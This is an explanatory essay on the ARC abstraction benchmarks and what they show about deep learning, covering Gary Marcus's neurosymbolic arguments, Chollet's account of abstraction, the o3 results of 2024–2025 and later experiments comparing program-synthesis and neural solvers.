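# Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic advocates on what ARC shows about deep learning

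## ARC puzzles and the theoretical case for adding symbols

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of visual puzzles that measure how well a machine or a person can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a Google researcher, published it in 2019. People solve most of the puzzles without practice, but AI systems failed at them for years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, attributes failures of this kind to a general weakness of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Nearly all current AI rests on this method, and Marcus has argued since the 1990s that such networks lack a dependable way to represent abstract rules. He proposes combining them with symbol manipulation, which is computation by explicit rules over variables and structured expressions,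 as in algebra or program code. Systems that combine the two are called neurosymbolic AI. Chollet also wants a combination, but for different reasons, and the difference affects what an ARC score can show.

### A sample puzzle

An ARC task, as Mitchell (2021) explains in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the left grid turns into the right one. Then comes a single grid that the solver has to transform in the same way. Here is an invented task, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

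```
Pair 1            Pair 2            New grid
3 0 0    0 0 3    4 0 0    0 0 4    8 0 0 2 0
3 3 0 →  0 3 3    0 6 0 →  0 6 0    0 0 9 9 1  →  ?
0 0 5    5 0 0    1 1 0    0 1 1
```

The rule is "mirror left to right", so the answer is 0 2 0 0 8 above 1 9 9 0 0. Most people see this at once. But swapping columns one and three and leaving column two alone also fits both worked pairs. On the wider grid, this second rule turns the top row into 0 0 8 2 0, which is wrong. The correct rule moves the cell in column c to column w + 1 − c, where w is the grid's width. The two rules give identical results when w is 3, but only the rule with a variable still works when w is 5.

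In program code, the correct rule takes one short line (reverse every row) and works for any width. A neural network instead turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs match the examples. If a network has separate weights for each cell, training on three-column grids does not train the weights for columns four and five. Most of the theoretical dispute is about whether networks can learn something equivalent to a rule in which width is a variable, and what they need to do so.

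Chollet chose his material to isolate this ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes tasks that involve no language or pictures of real things, only elementary notions such as counting, containment and symmetry, which he considers close to innate. He made 1,000 tasks, most of them by hand so that developers could not reverse-engineer a single program that generated them, and kept some private. He judged that no existing machine learning technique could make progress on them, and he advised researchers to treat ARC as program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that reproduces a set of input-output examples. He also acknowledged that nobody had established that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and that a solver might find unintelligent shortcuts. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successors are ARC-AGI-2, which also uses static grids,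 and ARC-AGI-3, which uses small games with no instructions.

### Marcus's three requirements

Marcus set out his position in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and has kept to it. He restated it in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) as three things a system needs.

- **Operations over variables.** In the equation y = 3x + 2, x can be any number. Set x to 3 and y is 11, and the equation holds just as well for a value of x that has never come up before. The mirror rule has the same character, with w as its variable.
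- **Structured representations.** "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words. A system has to represent who does what to whom, so that it can build the meaning of the whole from the parts and their arrangement.
- **Individuals kept apart from kinds.** A database holds a record for each person and can update it. Google's chatbot Meena had no such record, and in a transcript that Marcus (2020) reproduced in *The Next Decade in AI* it named one band as its favourite and then, a line later, as its least favourite. Marcus says he warned in 2001 that systems without records for individuals would overgeneralise, and he counts the false statements of today's chatbots as the result.

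The first requirement rests on Marcus's claim that neural networks do well on cases that lie among their training examples but badly at out-of-distribution generalisation, which means handling cases outside them. His standard illustration goes back to work he published in 1998. A multilayer perceptron, the textbook form of neural network, is trained to copy binary numbers but is shown only even numbers, which all end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111, it returns 1110. Marcus reports that adding layers or units makes no difference.

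This is because training changes a weight leading out of an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input digit was always 0, so those weights never changed. The last output digit was also always 0, so training pushed that output towards 0 whatever the input. What the network had learned about copying the other digits was stored in other weights and could not carry over to the last digit.

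The result is clear but narrow. A convolutional network would largely escape the problem because it applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about one digit applies to all of them. Marcus says that success depends on how the task is set up, and he often cites convolution as an example of useful built-in structure. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network needs the right structure to generalise, but it does not establish that the structure has to be symbolic.

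For that stronger claim he relies on two further kinds of evidence. The first is failures in larger systems. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) cited a study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of sixteen systems that answer questions about a passage of text. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. He also cited a system that had mastered the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. The second is developmental. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants about two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta", and the infants then recognised the same ABB pattern in new syllables. Of all his evidence, this experiment is the closest to an ARC task, because it involves applying an abstract rule from a few examples to new material. It shows that human learners extend such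 rules early in life, but not which brain mechanism they use.

### Whether a network could learn to use symbols

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, attributed to Marcus the view that a system that does not start with symbol manipulation will never have it. Marcus answered within months that he had never held this view. On whether a system could learn symbol manipulation, he wrote in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), "Of course it could". In 2001 he had thought this unlikely, but not impossible. He does insist that a system must start with either symbol manipulation itself or a learning mechanism powerful enough to acquire it, and he thought that the deep learning systems of 2022 had neither.

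Marcus denies that intelligence can do without symbols. He borrows a distinction that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew in 1988. On one view, neural networks are the hardware on which symbol manipulation runs, as brain cells might be. On the eliminative view, networks replace symbols altogether. Marcus rejects only the eliminative view, and in 2020 he stated what would count against his position. If researchers looked inside a network that really works and found parts that play the roles of variables and operations over variables, he would call it a victory for both neural networks and symbols. If they found nothing of the kind, he would count it as a defeat for symbol manipulation.

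That test is fair but demanding, and a benchmark score is not enough to carry it out. If a pure neural network solved every ARC puzzle, Marcus could still reply that it had learned to implement symbols, and only an examination of its internals could show whether he was right. His forecasts are easier to check. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he wrote that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained mainly to predict text, would never work reliably because they answer based on similarity to what they have encountered before. If LLMs kept solving unfamiliar problems over a long period without symbolic tools, that would be strong evidence against his forecast, even if his deeper theory survived.

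### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

In an October 2024 talk with Mike Knoop, his co-founder in the ARC Prize competition, Chollet said that an LLM resembles a database of small programs, each mapping a type of situation to a response. A prompt works like a query that fetches one of them. His example in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) is the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. LLMs of the time could decode the shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. He concluded that they could not adapt to even slight novelty. This conclusion was too strong, because two months later OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet, in a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, credited it with adapting to new tasks.

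The more durable part of the talk is a theory of abstraction. Abstracting means comparing several things, dropping the details that differ and keeping what they share. Chollet says there are exactly two ways to compare them.

The first way is to compare items by distance. The system places each item at a point in a continuous space, measures how far apart the points are, and merges near neighbours into a prototype. On his account, perception, intuition and deep learning all work this way. The second way is to compare items by program structure. The system treats each item as a small program, a graph of linked operations, and looks for parts of the graphs that match exactly. Programmers do this when they notice that two pieces of code perform the same steps on different data and replace both with one function.

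In the sample puzzle, the three-column grids and the five-column grid have little in common cell by cell, and a measure of distance on the raw cells gives no reason to group them. But all three transformations can be written as the same program, which reverses each row.

Chollet's 2019 paper had already sketched how a machine could find the program. The researcher first writes a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit grids, such as flipping, recolouring or extending a line. The machine then generates combinations of these operations and keeps the ones that reproduce every worked pair. It ranks the remaining programs, for instance by simplicity, and runs the best few on the new grid. This needs hardly any data, since two or three pairs can be enough to rule out the wrong programs. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length.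 A DSL with 50 operations allows 50 one-step programs, 2,500 two-step programs and 6.25 million four-step programs, not counting the settings that each operation may take.

Chollet proposes using the first kind of abstraction to make the second practical. A chess player calculates exact sequences for only the two or three moves that look promising, and relies on experience to pick them out. In the same way, a trained network can narrow down which programs to try, and exact search can check them. A network can also parse a grid into objects before the search begins. Knoop and Chollet present this as a route to solving ARC and to general intelligence. The argument rests on an analogy with human thought and on the known drawbacks of each method. It makes the hybrid plausible, but it does not prove that distance-based learning can never approximate the second kind of abstraction well enough.

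### Where Marcus and Chollet agree and differ

Chollet commented on a draft of Marcus's 2018 paper, which opens with Chollet's remark about diminishing returns in deep learning. The two diagnose its problems in nearly the same way. Chollet calls a function abstract when it takes a variable, and his example of a proper model is an addition algorithm that gives the exact answer for any input. Marcus's first requirement is the same idea in different words. Both borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. Neither wants to drop deep learning. Marcus compared it in 2018 to a power screwdriver, a good tool in a box that also needs hammers and wrenches.

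Chollet and Marcus differ over what the hybrid is for. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. Skill alone is not intelligence under this definition, because enough training data can produce any level of it. Marcus cares about efficient learning too. Inefficient learning is the first of ten complaints in his 2018 list, where he gives the example of an invented word, "schmister", that a person can use correctly after hearing one definition. But he also wants a system that gets its facts right, has common sense and keeps an accurate model of the world. He calls hybrids necessary but not sufficient, and his 2020 programme has three other parts: a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, methods for reasoning with it, and internal models of the situation at hand.

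ARC leaves most of that out on purpose. In one of his 2020 tests, Marcus told GPT-2, an early LLM, that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". No ARC puzzle tests for this sort of error, so a system could solve all of them and still make it. ARC also spares the solver from translating messy input into symbols, which Marcus regards as an unsolved problem, because the grids are already arrays of digits (although grouping the cells into objects still takes some work). Success on ARC would therefore largely meet Chollet's standard but only partly meet Marcus's. Failure is more awkward for defenders of pure deep learning, because the puzzles require so little knowledge that a shortage of facts cannot explain it.

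### How much Marcus relied on ARC before December 2024

Judging by his main statements, Marcus's case for adding symbols to deep learning relies very little on ARC. His 2018 paper came out almost two years before the benchmark existed. His 2020 essay, published three months after ARC appeared, quotes Chollet's paper on the brittleness of AI systems, but its own tests are text prompts to GPT-2. In his 2022 reply to Browning and LeCun, Marcus drew on infants, language, and the trouble Google's Minerva model had multiplying four-digit numbers. His July 2024 essay still relied on altered riddles, river-crossing problems and multiplication, although the ARC Prize had by then been running for a month with a million dollars on offer.

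ARC alone does not settle whether Marcus's theory is right. But if networks extend abstract rules poorly to new cases, as he argues, they should struggle with puzzles that require nothing else, and for five years they did. It is fair to count those years in his favour. By the same standard, later successes count against him, at least until someone shows that symbols produced them.

### The position in 2026

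The current statement of the neurosymbolic camp is Belle and Marcus (2026), *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which Marcus wrote with Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh. They list six limits of purely neural models:

1. They struggle with reasoning that has several nested parts, and they confuse correlation with cause.
2. They need a great deal of data.
3. They have no easy way to take in expert knowledge.
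4. People cannot see how they reach an answer.
5. They can produce outputs that break a rule which must hold.
6. They degrade when conditions drift away from the training data.

ARC is relevant to the first, second and sixth of these but barely to the others. Belle and Marcus cite Chollet's 2019 paper when they ask whether scale alone leads to general intelligence, but they do not discuss the puzzles.

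Belle and Marcus repeat that the neurosymbolic approach is likely necessary but not sufficient. They argue that reliable answers about the world require a model of the world, which symbolic structures can provide. Their evidence about LLMs comes mostly from studies published between 2022 and 2025, so it describes models older than the current ones. Their definition is also a difficulty, because they describe the field as a "broad church", a family of methods for coupling learning with reasoning. In a footnote, they leave open whether attaching a Python interpreter to a network counts in the same way as attaching a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true). If any network that can run code is neurosymbolic, the prediction that successful systems will be neurosymbolic becomes very easy to fulfil.

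### Objections from Sutton and LeCun

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to adding symbols because of the field's history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken them. "Adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", he later told Nature for the article that became Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

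Marcus replies that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, are closed domains with fixed rules or categories, while common sense is open-ended. Others point to Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, and Stockfish uses its tree for search. Chollet's program synthesis also fits Sutton's view, since it improves with more computing power. Sutton's objection does apply to the hand-written DSL, where a researcher decides in advance which operations matter.

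There is evidence that hand-built structure can help, at least on a small scale. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who builds hybrid systems for robots, told the magazine that a purely neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene are related. With a symbolic component, 10% of that data is enough to reach the same accuracy, and 1% gives 92%. Sutton could answer that someone had to choose the right symbols for that one task.

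LeCun's objection is that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning. Networks learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. This requires an output that varies smoothly. A logical step either happens or does not, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and training gets no signal about how to adjust that weight. Marcus quotes the post in which LeCun made this claim and attributes the objection to a failure of imagination.

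Marcus has the stronger argument here, because LeCun's point applies to only one way of combining neural networks with symbols, and working systems use others. In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, a language model suggests constructions and a separate deduction engine works out what follows. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the engine. Logic tensor networks, another family of methods, let a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, which makes logic smooth enough to train but loses some exactness.

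Browning and LeCun's better argument is that a hard-coded symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck of human design. They would rather let the network learn to handle symbols as people do, through experience. They add that critics have announced the limits of neural networks many times since the 1960s, and that each supposed limit proved surmountable. Marcus answers that past progress guarantees nothing, and that a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid system. Both sides now expect a capable system to manipulate symbols, and much of their dispute is over how much of the machinery engineers should build in beforehand.

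LeCun's recent work shows that a substantive disagreement remains. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a pure LLM does no search and cannot plan, and that intelligence depends on abstract representations and a model of the world. These claims are close to Marcus's own, but the abstractions LeCun has in mind are continuous. A network learns which details of its input it cannot predict, discards them, and makes predictions from what is left. An optimisation procedure then uses those predictions to plan. The design does not need variables or program graphs. If it works, one can accept everything Marcus and Chollet say about the abstraction missing from today's networks and still reject adding symbols.

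## The o3 score of December 2024 and Marcus's objections

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI gave a live demonstration of o3, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark and the competition, took part in the broadcast. It had tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1, where the model scored 75.7%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet put GPT-3's score in 2020 at 0% and GPT-4o's in 2024 at 5%.

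That figure comes from the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished to catch models that have only memorised the public ones. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, and the run stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit. In a second run, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%. Before the test, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, a separate collection of puzzles.

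Marcus published two responses within days. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, he called the best results "truly impressive" and named ARC among them. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he accepted that the test had followed its own rules. He objected to many viewers' conclusion that OpenAI had reached or nearly reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can.

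### Practice on public puzzles

Marcus pointed out that o3 had practised on what he believed were hundreds of public examples before taking the test, which a viewer could easily have missed. He was right about the number, since o3 trained on 75% of the 400 puzzles in the training set, or 300. He also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system close to AGI would not need special training for a particular task. People don't need such training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by the test's organisers, describes a study in which members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any training, and at least two people solved each puzzle.

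The obvious reply is that the training set is meant for training, and that o3 scored 75.7% on different puzzles. Training on similar puzzles alone also doesn't take an ordinary language model very far. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on artificially generated ARC-style puzzles. It solved only 18.3% of the public evaluation puzzles until they added further techniques. Their model was probably much smaller than o3, so the comparison is loose.

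Marcus's objection about the missing control was stronger. Nobody had reported testing o3 without the ARC training, so nobody could tell how much of the score came from that training. Chollet acknowledged the gap in his report and, by Marcus's account, agreed publicly that such a test would have been best. The closest substitute is a model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 and said it had not trained directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 53% on the semi-private set. It is a poor control, because it differed from the December model in other ways and its training data probably included ARC puzzles from the web. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so the 300 practice puzzles probably don't explain most of the jump.

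### Rival systems, cost and open-ended problems

Marcus also complained that two graphs, one from OpenAI and one from Chollet, made the advance look bigger by leaving out other groups' work. He singled out Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, whose result he placed halfway between o3 and its predecessor, o1. The complaint has some merit. Chollet mentioned further down in his report that brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private evaluation set.

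But the MIT result falls short of o3's. Akyürek and colleagues, who belong to Andreas's group, used test-time training, adjusting a model's weights afresh for each puzzle. They held back one of the worked pairs and had the model predict it from the others, then repeated this with each pair in turn and with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the grids. After brief training on this material, the model attempted the real question. Combined with another group's program-synthesis system, the method solved 61.9% of the public evaluation puzzles, while o3 solved 82.8% at its cheaper setting. Marcus might have made more of the gain from adding a symbolic component, since the neural part alone scored 53.0%, about nine points lower than the combined system.

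Marcus relayed an estimate that the most accurate version of o3 was about 1,000 times as expensive as paying people to do the puzzles. The estimate was close, since ARC Prize's revised price for the 87.5% run is $4,560 a puzzle, against roughly $5 for a person. The 75.7% run cost about $26 a puzzle, or five times the human price. Costs then fell quickly, as Chollet had expected. By April 2025, OpenAI's small o4-mini model could score 21% for about five cents a puzzle, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, while the older o1-pro had needed about $11 for a comparable score. The high cost of o3 did not show that a network could not find abstract rules, but it did suggest that o3 found them differently from people, since the expensive run used tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) on each puzzle.

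Marcus's last objection has held up best. The demonstration covered only mathematics, programming and IQ-style puzzles. Marcus argued that in such fields a developer can predict roughly what problems will come up and generate huge numbers of practice examples in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems, where nobody can do this. Chollet could answer that each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which practice on the general format does not reveal. That defends the ARC score but gives no reason to expect similar success outside ARC. The organisers later acknowledged much the same limit in the benchmark's third generation. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize celebrated a near-perfect score but added that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

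### Step change or familiar limits

Chollet, by contrast, called o3 a qualitative shift in adapting to novelty, and argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same score. He saw an ordinary LLM as a database of small programs, which it could not combine into new ones. He thought that o3 could combine them by searching. In his view, it generated many chains of thought, each a list of steps for solving the puzzle, and some kind of evaluator model steered it towards the promising ones.

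OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating. If he was right, o3 came close to his own proposal for a network that guides a search over programs, but differed in two ways he considered important. First, its programs were sentences rather than code. A computer can run code and check the result exactly, but an English instruction such as "reverse each row" needs a model to carry it out and a model to judge it, and either may fail on unfamiliar material. Second, o3 relied on examples of reasoning from human experts and could not teach itself to search in the way that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself board games.

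Marcus wrote that nothing in the presentation suggested that anyone had "remotely solved" out-of-distribution generalisation. He and Chollet were looking at the same number, and much of their disagreement is over what makes a puzzle new. For Chollet, it is enough that the solver has never met the rule. Marcus asks whether the test cases resemble the training cases, and after 300 practice puzzles in the same format, built from the same elementary notions, the hidden ones can look like more of the same. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle this, because the company had not said what else it trained o3 on. But Marcus's standard is hard to satisfy. If practice on some ARC puzzles brings all the others inside the distribution, no score by a trained system could ever count as generalisation beyond it. (He later classed o3 as neurosymbolic, though neither of his December posts describes it that way.)

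Neither Chollet nor Marcus thought that o3 was AGI. Chollet pointed to very easy tasks that it still failed, including some of the roughly 9% of public puzzles that it could not solve even at the expensive setting. Marcus thought that passing ARC might be necessary for AGI but could not be sufficient, because the puzzles leave out so much.

### Whether the result replicated

In April 2025, Marcus made the more serious charge, in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, that the December score could not easily be reproduced. OpenAI had just released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize could not get complete results from its highest setting. Mike Knoop reported that after more than $50,000 of testing, the model had returned answers for fewer than half of the puzzles. The best stable score was 56%, from the medium setting. Marcus added that the MIT group's 61% from the previous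 November was arguably better, "if the measures are the same".

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one in the demonstration, which the testers now called o3-preview. The released version had less computing power available for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products. The Decoder added that it was smaller and had a different architecture. Its lower score therefore does not show that the December result failed to replicate. Marcus could fairly have said that OpenAI had advertised a capability in December that customers could not buy in April, and that outsiders could not rerun the original test. But the original score did not depend on OpenAI's word alone, because ARC Prize had measured it on its own unpublished puzzles.

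The comparison with MIT fails because the 61% came from the 400 public puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues had also submitted their system for the semi-private test, where it scored 47.5%. ARC Prize reports that the released o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the same semi-private set, slightly below the 56% in Marcus's post. ARC Prize counted seven puzzles as wrong because o3 returned no answer.

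| System | 400 public puzzles | 100 semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| MIT system with program synthesis | 61.9% | 47.5% |
| o3-preview, cheaper setting | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, expensive setting | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Released o3, medium setting | – | 53% |

On the same puzzles, the released o3 was ahead of the MIT system by five or six points. With only 100 puzzles, that gap could easily be chance. But the MIT group had built its system specifically for ARC, including the rotated grids, whereas OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 on ARC. The 53% is therefore more awkward for Marcus than he acknowledged in his post, because the test was fairly close to the experiment he had asked for in December.

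### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet also wrote in his December report that early tests suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, then still in preparation, even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Marcus quoted this passage at length and called it the most important part of the report. Both men reasoned that if a powerful model fails a set of puzzles that people find easy, it lacks something that people have.

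ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In April, ARC Prize reported that the released o3 scored 2.9% on it at the medium setting. This was lower than forecast, although the forecast had been for the more powerful preview model.

The released o3 fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while people did about as well on the new puzzles as on the old ones. This was probably the best evidence for a missing ingredient that ARC supplied after o3's debut. Akyürek and colleagues cite an average human score of 60.2% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and The Decoder gives about 60% for ARC-AGI-2, though these averages come from separate studies and the match is rough. A solver that understood how to build new rules from old ones should not have dropped so far. The drop looks more like what Marcus predicts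 for a system whose skill depends on its training examples.

At first, systems entered in the ARC Prize contest did only slightly better. The best entry of 2025 reached 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his fellow organisers still held that AI models' reasoning depended on how well their training had covered the relevant knowledge.

The gap closed in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four contest teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. The best of their systems, Yi-Chia Chen's, scored 91.25% in an offline evaluation with a hidden test set, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

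The 3% was still sound evidence that the o3 of 2025 lacked something the puzzles required. But a low score does not identify what is missing, and it is a poor guide to how long the lack will last. Developers got from 3% to 95.8% in about nineteen months, so it was wrong to conclude from the 3% that systems built on language models could not do such puzzles. It may still be true that they cannot do them without symbols, since the scores alone do not show whether the successful systems used symbols, searched for longer or had been trained on more puzzles of the same kind. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to compare versions of the solvers with and without each component.

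## Experiments with ARC solvers

Most attempts to add symbols to an ARC solver use program synthesis, while other teams rely on neural networks alone. Comparing the two approaches comes closest to testing directly whether the symbolic part matters.

### How program synthesis solves a puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle small enough to solve by hand:

```
Pair 1        Pair 2        New grid
1 0    0 5    0 0    0 0    3 3 0
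0 0 →  0 0    2 0 →  0 5    0 3 0  →  ?
```

Suppose the DSL has three operations: *flip* mirrors the grid left to right, *turn* rotates it a quarter-turn clockwise, and *paint* changes every coloured cell to colour 5.

1. The solver generates programs in order of length. There are three with one operation and nine with two.
2. It runs each program on the first pair. No one-step program gives the right output. Four two-step programs do: flip and paint in either order, and turn and paint in either order.
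3. It runs those four on the second pair. Turning moves the coloured cell to the top left instead of the bottom right, which rules out both programs that use it.
4. It applies a surviving program to the new grid. Both survivors give 0 5 5 above 0 5 0.

Real puzzles need many more operations. With 100 operations and five steps, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible programs. A computer that tests 10,000 programs a second would need more than eleven days to test them all for one puzzle. If a neural guide of the kind Chollet proposes keeps only ten operations at each step, 100,000 programs remain, and testing them takes ten seconds. But the guide may discard an operation the solution needs. If it keeps the right operation 90% of the time at each step, it keeps the whole five-step program only 59% of the time.

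A program can also fit every worked pair and still be wrong. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, measured how often this happens to FairlySymbolic, a solver that uses no neural network and improves its programs by mutating and recombining them. On ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation puzzles, it found programs that fitted all the worked pairs of 164 puzzles but solved only 110. On the training puzzles, 95% of the fitting programs with one rule also got the test grid right, compared with 47% of those with four or more rules. In one failure, the program drew lines from isolated cells towards other objects, which reproduced all four worked pairs. The test grid had extra cells in the path of those lines, and the program joined them up as well.

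Harder puzzles tend to need longer programs, so length itself may not cause the errors. But the result qualifies the argument for symbols, because a rule with variables applies exactly to any new grid even when it is the wrong rule.

### From brute force to programs written by language models

Johan Wind won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a brute-force search over hand-written grid operations, which solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024 the record was only 33%. It rose to 55.5% during that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2024), and by then most entrants used neural networks.

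Also in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a language model in place of both the DSL and the guide. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle, and the solver ran them on the worked pairs and kept those that fitted. It scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1. (A similar loop of writing and testing code later worked on ARC-AGI-3's games, in the Schema system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe.)

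By Chollet's figures, GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered directly. Part of Greenblatt's gain over that score may come from extra computing power, because his hybrid made thousands of attempts, so his result may be weaker evidence for hybrids than it seems. A fair test has to use the same model and the same amount of computing power for both approaches.

### A comparison at a matched budget

In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues set out to run such a test on ARC-AGI-2. In their system, ordinary code first splits each grid into objects and records their colours, sizes and positions. A language model, o4-mini, then checks which of 22 hand-written patterns might explain the change from input to output, such as filling a cavity or letting an object fall until something blocks it. The system keeps the patterns that recur across the example pairs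 and passes them as a hint to a second model, Grok-4, which usually writes the answer.

The system scored 24.4% on the public evaluation puzzles, while Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% and the best language model in the comparison, GPT-5 Pro, scored 18.3%. Das and colleagues say they matched the number of tokens, and conclude that a larger token budget can't explain the gap. Readers can't easily check this, because the paper gives token counts only for a different benchmark and provides only formulas for ARC.

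In their second, more informative experiment, they kept Grok-4 as the solver and switched off the hints, the voting or both. With voting on, Grok-4 answers several times and the system takes the most common colour for each cell.

| | Single answer | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| With hints | 20.5% | 24.4% |

The hints raise the score more than the voting does, whichever is added first. Das and colleagues concede that these public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, but that would tend to raise all four scores. A bigger problem is that the hints rely on other language models, since o4-mini detects the patterns and Claude Opus 4 helps describe the objects. Some of the gain may come from these models rather than from the symbols. Das and colleagues say that the experiment does not fully isolate the causes.

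Another solver tested in the same paper makes it harder to tell what accounts for the hybrid's score. Jeremy Berman's ARC Lang Solver has no DSL and no code for finding objects. A language model proposes a rule in plain English, a model applies the rule to the worked pairs, and the solver revises the rules that come closest. It scored 26.6% when Das and colleagues ran it, slightly more than their hybrid. English rules therefore did at least as well here as the hand-written patterns, although Chollet had counted it as a weakness of o3 that its programs were in English. Both solvers test a proposed rule against all the examples, and that may matter more than the notation.

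### Solvers without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe AlexNot, an ARC solver with no neural network. It evolves small programs, preferring those that are short and leave few errors, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts to guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 16 of 120, for $0.000035 each. According to ARC Prize, the winner of the 2025 contest, NVARC, spent $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger say AlexNot's score is on a par with the top three in that contest. It is close to the third-placed team's 12.64%, but that team was working on private puzzles, whereas anyone designing a solver can study the public ones.

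Still, 13% is an achievement for a method many researchers had dismissed. The score depends heavily on the solver's design. FairlySymbolic also has no neural network, and it solved only 3 of the same 120 puzzles.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, though Das and colleagues list its score as 27.6%, so AlexNot probably added between four and eight points. Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart.

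Combining the neural solver NVARC with the symbolic solver AlexNot helped, but almost any two solvers that fail on different puzzles will gain from being combined. NVARC was not also paired with a second neural solver of a different design, so it is unclear whether AlexNot helped because it was symbolic or just because it differed from NVARC.

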